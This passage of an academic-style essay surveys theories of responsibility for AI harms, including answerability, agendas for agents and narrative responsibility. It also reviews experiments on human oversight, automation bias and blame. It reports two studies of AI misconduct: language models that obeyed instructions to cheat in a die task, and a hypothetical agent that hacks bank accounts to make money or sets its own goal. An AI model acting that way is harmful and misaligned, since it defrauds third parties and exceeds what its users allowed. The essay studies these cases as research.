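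This could make people answerable for almost everything, since even a driver who skidded on black ice could have taken the bus. Kiener and his co-authors limit the duty by tying it to roles, so a person answers only for the types of harm her role required her to guard against. For example, a group leader must guard against leaks of confidential work, but probably not against a correspondent's bad marriage.

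A person can also answer for a harm without being to blame for it. The group leader might justify what happened by showing that the agent was right to turn the students away that week. She might excuse herself by admitting that the agenda was inadequate but showing that she could not reasonably have known this. She might show that the agent did not cause the harm, or that the harm lay outside her role. If none of this is true, she can apologise. She is open to blame only if she has neither a justification nor an excuse. The student is entitled to one of these replies even if no engineer can reconstruct why the agent did what it did.

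Relying on roles raises the same difficulty as Naoe's unequal shares, because watching the gravel banks was nobody's job. Baum and colleagues could reply that roles carry obligations that no job description mentions, as a supervisor's role does, and that whoever runs a dam takes on duties to the river. This is plausible, but people must first agree on what the role of running a dam involves, and they may disagree about that.

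Luck is a further complication. Suppose two group leaders write the same careful agenda, and an impostor tricks only one of their agents into sending him a manuscript. Baum and colleagues accept that their theory shifts luck without removing it. They reply that answerability does not depend on how events turn out, and that the unlucky leader can excuse herself because she was not at fault. In practice, only the unlucky leader will face a furious collaborator. That seems tolerable as long as she has to explain herself and is not punished, but it would be much less fair if her employer treated every explanation as an admission of fault.

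They also acknowledge that control can be illusory, since a company can keep an agenda, a log and a record of revisions when nobody has controlled anything. The theory cannot prevent this, but it can help an auditor recognise it, because an agenda that never changes is a bad sign. Inspection also takes time and attention that employers may not provide, and experiments are needed to establish whether people can do it well. Finally, the group leader may be limited in what she can write by the rules of her university and funders.

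Baum and colleagues restrict their account to one person supervising one or more agents. They leave out cases where an institution or several people are in charge. This is a large omission, because most of the systems people worry about belong to companies and public bodies.

### Too many people to ask

If the provider's software was faulty and the group leader's role covered the harm, both are answerable. Kiener (2025), in *AI and responsibility*, argues that this is normal with AI, and that the problem is how to deal with an abundance of responsible people.

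An abundance of responsibility is not puzzling if, as Baum and colleagues hold, adding another responsible person does not reduce anyone else's responsibility. Two people who carelessly leave the same gate open, for example, are each fully answerable for the escaped bull. Floridi similarly holds that everyone in the network is fully responsible, but he starts from who contributed to the harm, while Kiener and his co-authors start from who had a duty to guard against it. Starting from duty avoids some of the unfairness of Floridi's rule, since a person who contributed by accident and had no such duty would not have to answer for the harm.

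They consider an abundance of answerable parties manageable because it only requires deciding whom to ask first. That may be optimistic, since a shop and a courier can both be fully answerable for a lost parcel and still refer the customer to each other. A law or contract has to name who must reply first and who may pass the complaint on.

*Closing the Responsibility Gap* (Gong, 2025) offers a rule that could help rank the people involved by responsibility. When nobody seems responsible for a bad outcome, the main responsibility should go to people who voluntarily did something that put the situation beyond control and who expected to benefit personally from it. At the dam, the managers who installed the agent to raise profits would bear the main responsibility, well ahead of the operator. Gong claims that every responsibility gap contains at least one such person. This is doubtful if "benefit"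 has its ordinary meaning. A volunteer who sets up an agent to answer a charity's letters may expect nothing for herself except some free time, and it would be odd if her answerability depended on that benefit.

Gogoshin (2024) takes a more sceptical view in *A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI*, accepting that AI produces responsibility gaps but denying that they are new or especially bad. On this view, people's practices of praise and blame were already flawed and often did harm, and the people and purposes behind an AI system matter more than the gaps. Sceptics of this kind mostly reject the idea that wrongdoers deserve to suffer blame simply because of what they did. Gogoshin notes that philosophers widely agree this criticism does not undermine answerability. For example, someone who thinks that no one ever deserves punishment can still expect the group leader to write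 to her students.

Gogoshin also discusses the philosopher Elinor Mason, who thinks people can extend their responsibility by choosing to take it, for example for biases they didn't know they had. Mason has personal relationships in mind, where valuing the relationship gives a person a reason to take responsibility. A utility has no such relationship with a salmon or with most of its customers, so if responsibility depended on someone choosing to take it, many harms would have no one responsible for them.

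### Who can be hurt by an answer

Shannon Vallor and Tillmann Vierkant argued in *Find the Gap* (2024) that the focus on lack of control and knowledge is misleading. Psychologists have plenty of evidence that people often don't know why they act as they do and control their behaviour less than they think, yet people still hold one another responsible. Vallor and Vierkant explain this practice by its effects. Children and adults become more sensitive to moral reasons partly because others resent them, thank them and complain to them.

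Holding someone responsible works only if they can feel it. A doctor who gives careless advice has to face the patient, and may lie awake afterwards. Vallor and Vierkant think that the real gap with AI is one of vulnerability. The person subject to an automated decision is vulnerable to a system that is not vulnerable to her in return and cannot be hurt by her anger.

Their account explains why an excellent automatic explanation can leave people dissatisfied. It also suggests testing any scheme of answerability by asking whether the person who answers has anything to lose. The head of the research group probably passes, because she will meet the student in the corridor. A company passes less easily. If a junior employee reads out apologies while the managers who chose the system never hear the complaints, the employee is vulnerable, but the complaints do not affect the people who could change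 anything.

A thick-skinned executive is no less responsible than a sensitive one, though the account would imply otherwise if it were the whole story. Vulnerability matters mainly because it helps people improve, and institutions can use fines and dismissals to create some of it in people who lack it by temperament.

### Making sense of a system and resisting it

All the theories so far start from a harm or an aim that people can identify. Coeckelbergh also writes about "narrative responsibility." People make sense of their lives and of one another by telling stories, and he thinks they are responsible for doing so. AI now influences these stories by sorting people and events into categories and suggesting what is important about them. People should therefore interpret what AI contributes and, if necessary, resist it.

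A risk score gives only a brief account of a defendant. It might classify a man as likely to reoffend because he is young and has moved house five times. A judge who asks why he moved may learn that he was in foster care, and could then refuse to treat the moves as a sign of bad character. Asking is worthwhile even if the score is right.

The normative agenda tends to leave out this part of being a critical moral agent. A principal who checks the records against her agenda will notice when the agent departs from her aims, but she is less likely to notice that the aims were bad. At the dam, every record might be consistent with the utility having met its legal minimum all night, and someone would still have to be willing to say that the night was a disaster.

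Narrative responsibility is weaker as a way of settling disputes. Utilities also employ professionals to tell their stories, and an appealing account may be false, so people still need the flow records and a count of the dead fish. Coeckelbergh's idea is best understood as a duty, shared by the public and whoever runs the system, to keep asking what the records leave out.

### Decisions that a person owes to another

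Christine Susienka argues in *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026) that some decisions should not go to AI at all, however good the oversight. The paper discusses judges who sentence defendants and doctors who decide on treatment. Unlike a soldier facing a missile, these judges and doctors usually have time to think, and they already have duties to the particular defendant or patient.

Susienka argues that a person facing a life-changing decision deserves what the philosopher Stephen Darwall called recognition respect, the respect owed to people simply as moral agents and equals. To give it, someone must appreciate what the decision means for this person's life and take it on as their own, which she calls bearing the moral weight. In her view, an AI system cannot do that. If a judge merely reports an AI system's output, nobody has borne the weight, and the defendant has not received the respect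 he was owed, even if an expert judge would have passed the same sentence.

She also thinks handing over such decisions is bad for those who would have made them. A judge who regularly has to sentence people under a harsh law may come to doubt the law. If software passes the sentences, fewer people will be in a position to have that doubt. She concludes that people should have a right to a human decision in at least some cases, and that the public should debate which ones.

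Susienka thinks the obvious compromise, having a person review and sign the software's decision, would rarely be enough, because reviewers are under pressure to agree with the machine and the review adds another layer between the decision and the person affected.

Her argument is strongest on what a good judge does and weaker on statistics. She writes that we can learn nothing about an individual case from probability, but a doctor who recommends an operation relies on how earlier patients fared, and we would be alarmed if she didn't. A human judge can also be bored, get through thirty cases in a morning, and bear none of the weight of deciding them. If the defendant is owed attention and not just a human signature, a right to a human decision will often fail to secure it.

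Susienka concedes that an AI decision may be better than one that comes years late. She also accepts that a defendant from a group that courts have treated unfairly may prefer an AI decision, and she would not forbid that choice. So the duty to decide in person is serious, but other considerations can outweigh it.

It also fits Baum and colleagues' scheme. The group leader could include a rule that the agent may rearrange a student's supervision but must never end it. Ending it would be her decision, and she would have to tell the student herself.

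### Adding the fish to the agenda

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that a system must respond to human moral reasons. They don't restrict whose reasons these are, except that the people must be human. This does not necessarily make such theories anthropocentric, because a human's reasons can be about anything. A vet's reason for giving a dog painkillers, for example, is that the dog is in pain.

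Under Veluwenkamp's amendment, a system has to track facts that count in favour of an action. If the suffering or death of a fish is such a fact, the system should track it even if no manager at the utility cares about fish. Here is how the agenda for the dam's new agent might look before and after someone adds the fish. In the invented figures used here, young fish strand when the flow falls below 14 units, and the legal minimum is 8.

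| Part of the agenda | Without the fish | With the fish |
|---|---|---|
| Purposes | Earn as much as possible from the water | Earn as much as possible without stranding young salmon |
| Authorisation boundaries | Never let the flow fall below 8 | Never let it fall below 14 while young salmon are on the gravel banks |
| Considerations | Prices, contracts and the level of the reservoir | Also, that stranding is bad for the fish whether or not anglers complain |
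| Escalation triggers | Wake the duty manager if a gate jams | Also wake her if the grid company needs power that would take the flow below 14 |

Suppose the agent is about to let the flow drop to 10. If there are young fish on the banks, it should release another 4 units. If they have already left for the sea, it may go ahead. An agent that behaves differently in the two cases is tracking the fish. One that keeps the flow at 14 all year would also save them, but it would be tracking a number, much as the image program tracked snow. If the river changed its course and the fish began to strand at 16, the second agent would still keep the flow at 14.

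The agent can do this only if it has information about fish, so somebody has to install a camera or send a biologist. The utility's managers also have to take the new lines seriously, which the theory of meaningful human control does not require. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven admit that a system may be under such control and pursue bad goals, so a utility with no interest in fish could have its agent under excellent control. The theory is therefore compatible with anthropocentrism but does not require it.

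The theory is still human-centred in a different way. If an artificial moral agent ever existed, its reasons would not count for tracking, simply because it was not human. According to the separation argument, this restriction is arbitrary, and replacing "human" with "moral agent" would remove it without weakening the theory.

It is harder to make managers answerable to the fish. For Baum and colleagues, the power to demand an answer belongs to those whose interests the agenda was meant to protect. They base this on the duties of the people in charge, so a utility could not avoid answering to the fish by leaving them out of the document. By that standard the salmon are owed an answer, but they cannot ask for one and would not understand it, so somebody else has to ask for them. Vallor and Vierkant's asymmetry is at its most extreme here, because the fish are completely exposed to the managers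 and cannot make them feel anything.

Susienka's argument is the most closely tied to human beings because it rests on human dignity and respect between moral agents. Taken strictly, it would not cover a newborn baby in intensive care, who is not yet a moral agent. Yet most parents would want a doctor, not a program, to decide whether to end treatment. Many people feel something similar when a vet puts down their dog. This suggests that someone should take responsibility for a grave decision because of what is at stake for the person or animal affected, whether or not they can recognise the respect this shows.

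This gives a reason for the last line of the table, though few people would extend it to every fish in a river, and nobody could run a dam that way. If the agent wakes the duty manager because a hospital has lost its supply, she has to choose between the patients and the fish. She may well let the flow fall to 11, and the hospital's need would justify it. If the grid company only wanted cheap power for the evening's football, she would need a much better justification than the agent's recommendation.

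## Experiments on whether people can oversee AI

An operator who may reject a schedule, or a group leader who reads her agent's records, protects people only if she can tell when the software has made a mistake and is willing to act. Psychologists, economists and medical researchers have tested how often people do both.

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, offer a useful way to sort the results. They take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and argue that a supervisor can do this only if she meets four conditions:

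- Causal power: she can change what the system does, or at least what follows from it. A stop button that is not connected to anything does not count.
- Epistemic access: she knows enough to see the risk and to see what would avert it.
- Self-control: she can decide what to do and then do it. Someone who watches a fleet of self-driving cars all day may be too bored to keep paying attention.
- Fitting intentions: she wants to reduce the risk. A racist who supervises a university's admissions software may use his position to reject the black applicants whom the software ranked highly.

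Sterz and colleagues argue that causal power, epistemic access and self-control are together enough for moral responsibility. The racist supervisor is therefore fully responsible for the rejections. An employer can't ensure good oversight just by naming a responsible person, because this supervisor is responsible and still makes the admissions worse.

Of the four conditions, the dam operator mainly lacked epistemic access.

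In most experiments, participants can overrule the software and the task is short enough for them to stay alert, so these experiments mainly test epistemic access and intentions. One exception is *Don't blame me* (2026), in which some participants supervised a drone without any meaningful choice about what it did. They felt less knowledgeable and less connected to its crash than participants who had a choice.

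### Hiring and lending with a biased adviser

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran one of the largest experiments on oversight, reported in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024). First, 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany played applicants. As a stand-in for a job, each had five minutes to add up as many sets of four numbers as possible. Each also received a small loan, which tripled in value, and decided how much to repay.

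The researchers used the results to train programs that predicted who would work well or repay generously. The "generic" programs used gender and nationality, and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" programs ignored both.

Then 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking each chose between two applicants twelve times. About a third had no AI, a third had a fair program and a third had a generic one. Their pay depended on how well one of the applicants they chose had done. The researchers showed everyone who had a program how it graded each characteristic. They also told those with the generic program that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, which is a clearer warning than most supervisors in real companies get.

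The professionals mostly decided for themselves. Even when the program rated one applicant two grades higher than the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. They were as likely to follow the generic program as the fair one. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the program's recommendations.

The programs still influenced who got picked. Without AI, the professionals tended to favour women, although 51% had said beforehand that they preferred men. With the fair program this gender gap disappeared, and with the generic program they favoured men. The generic program also led to discrimination against Italians, and the fair one did not reduce bias by nationality.

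Gaudeul and colleagues say they found algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a program's advice even when it is good. They contrast it with automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should have raised doubt. The money that participants gave up is consistent with algorithm aversion. But the reversal shows that people can reject most of a program's advice and still absorb its biases, because a small influence in the same direction on every decision adds up.

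The professionals' own preferences had the same influence on their choices whether or not they had an AI. The AI did not help prejudiced people discriminate more precisely, which some researchers had feared would happen even with a fair program.

Thirteen participants also gave interviews, which help show whether overseers have fitting intentions. They saw their job as representing their employer, were reluctant to challenge company guidelines, and put the company's interests ahead of their own idea of fairness when the two conflicted. They also asked for better guidance on when to override the software. The sample is small, but the attitude is common in offices. The EU Policy Lab (2025), the Joint Research Centre team behind the study, concluded that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it.

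### Doctors who receive wrong advice

Medical trials better isolate whether people can tell when an AI is wrong, since nearly all doctors want the right diagnosis. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made them up. The first ten were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

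| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings normally | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience clearly helped, but even the experts got more than half of these mammograms wrong. The figures probably overstate the danger from any real product, since a hospital is unlikely to keep using one that gets 30% of its mammograms wrong.

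A language model also gives its reasons in confident prose, which may make its mistakes harder to spot. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a test of this in the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course on using AI and evaluating its output. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers planted serious errors in three of the six recommendations.

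The physicians who received unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those who received recommendations with planted errors scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). For the single most likely diagnosis, it was 18.3 points. These are averages over all six cases, so if the whole loss came from the three cases with errors, the errors lowered the reasoning score in those cases by about 28 points.

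Participants could choose whether to look at ChatGPT's recommendations. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% in both groups did. The trial had no group without ChatGPT, so it could not test whether doctors do worse with unreliable AI advice than with no AI advice.

Doctors can also err by ignoring correct advice. *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment* describes an earlier trial in which a language model did not significantly improve the diagnoses of 50 physicians, although the model did better alone. *AI Consilium* (2026), a paper on AI as a second opinion, describes a later trial on managing patients' care. In that trial, physicians with GPT-4 scored higher than those without it, but they took longer and did not clearly beat GPT-4 alone.

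Results may differ in real clinics. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in which researchers compared doctors' notes on patients who had used the chatbot with notes on patients who had not. A program trained to tell the two sets apart did little better than chance, so the doctors were evidently not copying what the chatbot wrote. However, the researchers did not plant any errors, so the trial doesn't show what the doctors would have done with a bad recommendation.

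### Cheating by vague instruction

A supervisor's intentions may depend partly on how she gives her orders. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports 13 experiments on this. In the basic task, an American participant saw ten rolls of a die on a screen and reported each one, earning one cent per point reported. The true rolls added up to 35, so someone who reported ten sixes gained 25 cents by lying.

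The first study had 597 participants. Some reported the rolls themselves, and the others had a simple program do it and instructed it in one of three ways. The last column of the table shows how many participants would have counted as honest if they had answered at random.

| How the participant reported | Honest participants | Honest by pure chance |
|---|---|---|
| Reported each roll in person | about 95% | almost 0% |
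| Wrote a rule for each number on the die | about 75% | almost 0% |
| Chose one of three sets of examples to train the program | about 50% | 33% |
| Set a dial with seven positions, from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit" | about 15% | 14% |

In a second study, 801 participants could choose whether to delegate. About half did, and their honesty varied with the type of instruction in almost exactly the same way.

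Köbis and colleagues explain the pattern by people's moral reluctance to see themselves as cheats. A person who writes "if the die shows one, report six" has to admit to herself that she is ordering a lie, but if she turns a dial towards profit, she can get the same money without giving that order.

This is plausible, but the 15% figure needs care. Only one of the dial's seven positions counted as honest, so a participant who set it carelessly would probably have been classed as dishonest. Köbis and colleagues also compared the amounts that people's programs reported, which does not depend on this classification, and their main findings held. Vague goals seem to make people less honest, though perhaps by less than the table suggests.

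In later experiments, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for a human assistant and for an AI. The participants said they had asked for some cheating in about a quarter of these instructions. In the die task, they did not ask for significantly more cheating from the AI than from the human assistant.

When told to cheat as much as possible, the human assistants obeyed only about 25 to 40% of the time, even though Köbis and colleagues paid them to comply. The language models obeyed about 95% of the time in the die task and about 60% of the time in a second task, where participants declared their earnings and 35% of the declared amount went to the Red Cross.

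A subordinate who gives up a bonus rather than lie for the boss is a good example of a critical moral agent. Delegating to software removes that subordinate, which would matter even if managers were no more dishonest when delegating to machines than to people.

The language models were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3. Companies have since replaced them, so current models may comply more or less often. In the die task, a general reminder about fairness did little to stop the three newer models from complying. An explicit ban on misreporting the die, added at the end of the user's instruction, worked best. The dial results do not depend on any language model.

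These findings are a warning for anyone who writes the kind of agenda that Baum and colleagues propose. The instruction "Earn as much as possible from the water" is close to a dial set to profit. A manager who would never write "strand the salmon when it pays" might be comfortable writing that instruction, which is a reason to make her write specific limits as well as goals.

### Whether people and AI do better together

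*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured differences with Hedges' *g*, the gap between two average scores divided by how much individual scores typically vary. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

On average, people with AI did clearly better than people alone (*g* = 0.64). But they did slightly worse than people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23).

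The average hides a large difference. When people were better than the AI at the task, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46), and when the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse (*g* = −0.54). One set of experiments shows both outcomes with AI systems of equal accuracy:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
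| Identifying birds in pictures | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the software. If so, oversight works worst where companies most want to use AI, since they tend to buy software that outperforms their staff. Sterz and colleagues mention the irony that the people supervising a system are often the ones whose mistakes it was meant to eliminate.

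Accuracy is only one reason to keep a supervisor. A supervisor who slightly lowers the average score may still be worth having if she catches the one error in a thousand that would kill a patient. An experiment with thirty ordinary cases would probably not show this benefit.

These experiments mostly predate the spread of language models, but later medical evidence looks similar. *AI Consilium* cites a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors diagnosed better with AI than with conventional resources, but again did not clearly beat the AI alone.

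The most important reply to the meta-analysis is *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, September 2026). It re-examined the 74 papers that Vaccaro and colleagues had used and found that participants usually had no chance to learn. The typical experiment was a single session of about 30 decisions, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. Only ten of the papers included a condition with such feedback.

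When participants received explanations from the AI and also learned the right answers, the human-AI combination tended to outperform the better of the two working alone (*g* = 0.3). When they received only explanations, the combination did clearly worse than the better of the two (*g* = −0.31). The estimate of 0.3 is uncertain, with a 95% interval from −0.18 to 0.48. Berger and colleagues also had to compare results across experiments, because none of the 74 papers varied feedback within a single experiment.

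Their criticism of the older experiments is still convincing. Giving people a stranger's work for half an hour, and never telling them which parts were wrong, would be a poor test of whether they can supervise apprentices.

### Remedies

A judge who sees a high risk score before she reads the file is likely to notice the facts that support it. The obvious remedy is to have her form her own view first. Sterz and colleagues report that forcing people to think about a case for a while partly counters this effect, although people then like the system less.

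Everett and colleagues had the AI give its opinion either before or after the doctor's, and both orders helped the doctors. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) counts separately how often the AI corrected a doctor's first diagnosis and how often it misled the doctor. This is the right thing to measure, but only five junior specialists judged first, which is too few to support firm conclusions. Judging first also leaves a record of what the person thought before seeing the AI's opinion, an advantage these trials do not measure.

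*Explanations* have been disappointing without feedback. Vaccaro and colleagues found that they made no significant difference on average. In an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, described in *AI Consilium*, a biased AI made clinicians less accurate, and pictures showing what it had relied on did not restore their accuracy. The professionals in the hiring experiment had a grade for every characteristic and still took on the program's bias.

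*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* tested different explanation formats on physicians reading radiology cases. Their accuracy was 5 percentage points higher with a standard answer and 2.5 points higher with a list of possible diagnoses, but both differences could easily be due to chance. *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, an opinion piece by researchers in The Parliament Magazine, describes an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard bad recommendations, even after an explanation and several rounds of experience. It calls for the law to require evidence that oversight works.

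Twenty hours of training did not protect the physicians in Pakistan from automation bias, though the trial had no untrained group, so they might have done even worse without the course. Sterz and colleagues cite evidence that people get better at catching errors if they train with a system that makes some. This approach, similar to pilots practising engine failures in a simulator, seems more promising than lectures about automation bias.

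*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a preprint from June 2026, reports a trial in which 72 physicians trained to use AI diagnosed six cases. They could consult ChatGPT-5.1, but its advice contained planted errors in three of the cases. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and a traffic-light signal for each recommendation. This half scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).

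This is the clearest success among the recent medical trials. The doctors did better partly because the traffic light showed them when to doubt the model, but the light itself came from averaging the ratings of three other language models. This should work well as long as the models make different mistakes. If they all made the same error, the light would be green, and the doctor would have even less reason to question it.

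In a 2000 study by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, people working with an automated aid made fewer errors of automation bias if they expected to be held accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions.

Sterz and colleagues warn that requiring a supervisor to file a report every time she overrules the system can backfire. She may let a bad recommendation through because she isn't sure she could justify her doubts, whereas she never has to justify agreeing. An employer could correct this by also asking for reasons in a random sample of the cases where she agreed.

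### Long shifts, open questions and other species

All of these experiments were short. A physician who stays alert for 75 minutes may not do so in her third year with the same software, and short trials cannot measure the workload of a real job or the gradual loss of skill. The experiments also had more errors than most workplaces, with mistakes planted in half of the cases. A supervisor has less reason to keep checking a program that fails once a month, so the results may be too optimistic about how well people catch errors at work.

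The stakes were also low. The cases were written, so no patient could be harmed, and the most that anyone could earn from the die was 60 cents. People might be more careful with a real patient, and they might cheat more for a lot of money.

The experiments also leave out much of what a supervisor does. Baum and colleagues use the engineer Thomas Sheridan's list of five tasks for anyone in charge of an automated process: planning the work, teaching the machine, monitoring it, intervening, and learning for next time. The medical and hiring experiments are almost entirely about intervening, one recommendation at a time. Someone supervising an agent that moves a dam's gates all night has no such recommendations to accept or reject. Köbis and colleagues come closer to testing how people instruct an agent, but their participants did not inspect a long record of its actions and then revise their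 instructions.

Researchers also need a right answer to score against, such as the patient's actual disease or the number the die showed, so it is much easier to measure whether people catch a machine's mistakes than whether they question its aims. The professionals in the hiring experiment had no button for objecting that the program considered the wrong things. Some of them spoke with Gaudeul and colleagues afterwards and objected both to the choice of characteristics and to the idea that software could grade an interview. A critical moral agent is supposed to make this kind of criticism, but the twelve choices that the researchers scored did not capture it.

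The victims in these experiments were job applicants, borrowers, imaginary patients and the Red Cross. None of the experiments measured harm to an animal or a river, though an experiment could. In 2013, the economists Armin Falk and Nora Szech let people choose between money and the life of a surplus laboratory mouse, and found that more of them let the mouse die when they traded in a market than when they decided alone. Their experiment did not involve AI, but someone could combine it with the dial used by Köbis and colleagues to test whether people who would not sell a mouse's life themselves would set a program to "maximize profit" and let it do so for them.

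## Who gets blamed: questionnaire experiments and investigated accidents

The experiments on oversight ended once a participant had caught or missed the machine's mistake. In a real workplace, people would then start arguing about who was to blame. Psychologists study how people assign blame by giving them short invented cases and asking them to rate everyone involved. Investigators and courts have also examined some real cases, and their conclusions only partly match the ratings.

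### Two drivers in one car

*Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (Awad, Levine, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2020) describes a car with two drivers that kills a pedestrian. One driver steers, while the other watches and can take over. Either can be a person or a machine. The arrangement where a machine steers and a person watches resembles Tesla's Autopilot, and the reverse resembles Toyota's Guardian, which steps in when the human driver makes a mistake.

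The pedestrian dies in one of two ways. In a "bad intervention", the first driver is on a safe course and the second swerves into the pedestrian. In a "missed intervention", the first driver heads straight for the pedestrian and the second does nothing. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much each driver was to blame for the death and how much each had caused it. The answers to the two questions were so similar that the researchers combined them.

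After a bad intervention, people blamed whichever driver had swerved, and they blamed a machine about as much as a person. This pattern did not hold for missed interventions. The table shows average ratings from the first two studies, taken from an earlier version of the paper, *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (2018).

| Who steered | Who watched | Rating for the person | Rating for the machine or its maker |
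|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Machine | 78 | 53 |
| Machine | Person | 73 | 57 |
| Machine | Second machine | no person involved | about 68 each |
| Machine | Nobody | 33 (the passenger) | 76 |

A machine that failed to avoid the pedestrian got less blame when a human had also failed. The passenger in the last row scored 33 despite having no part in the driving.

Awad and colleagues predicted that juries would treat carmakers too leniently after such crashes, and concluded that safety standards might have to come from federal law. But the size of the effect varied widely. People scored about 17 points higher than machines in the first two studies. The gap was 11 points in the fourth study, in which 375 people recruited online read about the crash in a mock newspaper article. When the polling company YouGov ran the same test on a nationally representative sample of 2,000 Americans, the gap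 was only 2.6 points, which is statistically significant but too small for a carmaker to rely on in court.

### Robots in the potato field

The car experiments make it hard to separate people's views of machines from their views of the two roles. Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, avoided this problem by having each agent act alone. Their 513 American participants read about Jarvis, who manages a farm's potato fields and uses a fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Jarvis was an employee, a subcontracting company or a robot, and either knew about the pollution or did not. In some versions a dry season made the pollution severe and many people fell seriously ill, while in others rain diluted it and nobody fell ill.

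Blame depended most on whether Jarvis knew about the pollution. Participants blamed the company about as much as the employee, and they blamed the robot less than either when people fell ill. Oddly, they also tended to blame the robot less when people fell ill than when nobody did. Stuart and Kneer favour the explanation that once there are real victims, people look for a human who is really responsible. This is plausible, but the evidence for the odd result is thin. The difference was barely significant when the robot knew about the pollution (p = .047) and not significant when it did not.

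Kneer and Stuart's follow-up, *Playing the Blame Game with Robots*, varied the robot's abilities. In every version the robot had calculated a 20% risk of pollution and used the fertiliser anyway. The simplest robot had no concept of pollution or human health. A more advanced one had both concepts and could form hypotheses about what people think, and the most advanced also had something like emotions. The 347 participants blamed the simplest robot much less than the other two, and the emotions made no difference.

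Kneer and Stuart conclude that a sophisticated robot draws some blame away from the company that uses it. However, the drop in blame for the company fell just short of significance (p = .055), and it has a simpler explanation. A company makes a worse decision when it puts a robot with no concept of human health in charge of a dangerous chemical, and participants judged that decision to be clearly more wrong. If this explanation is right, participants blamed the company with the less sophisticated robot more because it had been more careless, and no blame moved from the other company to its robot.

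In both experiments, the bad outcome was that people became ill. Neither included a version in which the fertiliser killed only the frogs, so we do not know whether participants would have tried as hard to find a responsible human if the victims had been animals.

### An AI that hacks a bank

In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) studied people's judgments about agentic AI. In their basic case, a user tells an AI to make money and it does so by hacking into bank accounts. They varied how much the user had decided, and just over 50 British and American participants read each version.

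| What the user decided | Blame for the user | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| To make money, and to do it by hacking | 87 | 47 |
| Only to make money | 50 | 74 |
| Neither: the AI set its own goal | 49 | 73 |

An innocent instruction thus works as a partial excuse. That seems fair when the user had no idea what the AI would do. But the dial experiment by Köbis and colleagues suggests that vague orders make it easier to cheat with a clear conscience. If observers also blame people less for giving such orders, someone who wants to cheat for money has a further reason to give them.

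Carro and Lagnado then swapped the roles, so that an AI told a human to make money and the human decided to hack the bank. Participants gave the human 94 points of blame, 20 more than they had given the AI for the same decision.

In another version, the AI's developer had skipped the security tests that could have revealed the danger. Participants held the developer strongly responsible and blamed the user less, but their ratings of the AI hardly changed, so responsibility seems to have moved from one human to another.

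The last experiment raises the most worrying problem for relying on such ratings. Its description split the AI into a language model that planned the hack and a tool that carried it out. The user gave the same innocent instruction as before, but the user's blame rating fell from 50 to 28.

*Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators* tested the effect of wording with a story about "Dr. A.I.", a program whose dangerous health advice put many patients in hospital. Half the participants read sentences that described the program as acting, and the other half read sentences that described it as an instrument. The wording affected how responsible they held the program and its makers. Phrases such as "the AI decided" may therefore influence how people assign responsibility when they appear in a newspaper or are used in a courtroom.

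### Sharing a mistake with an AI

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) describes four studies, with about 1,800 participants, of how people assign responsibility within a team. In most of the scenarios, a two-member team at a bank had handled loans badly, for example by discriminating against applicants, and it was unclear which member had caused the problem. Participants rated the human employee between 7 and 14 points more responsible, out of 100, when the other member was an AI than when it was a human. They did this even when they imagined being the employee, although people usually prefer to blame someone else.

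Participants saw the AI as less autonomous, and Nyilasy and colleagues think this explains the shift. The researchers did not register their predictions in advance, which leaves more room for chance findings, but the effect appeared in all four studies.

Blaming the human more than the program may not be a bias. When two employees share a mistake, each can answer for half of the work. If one of them is a program that cannot answer for anything, only the human can be held to account. But it would be unfair to blame that person without also asking who put the team together.

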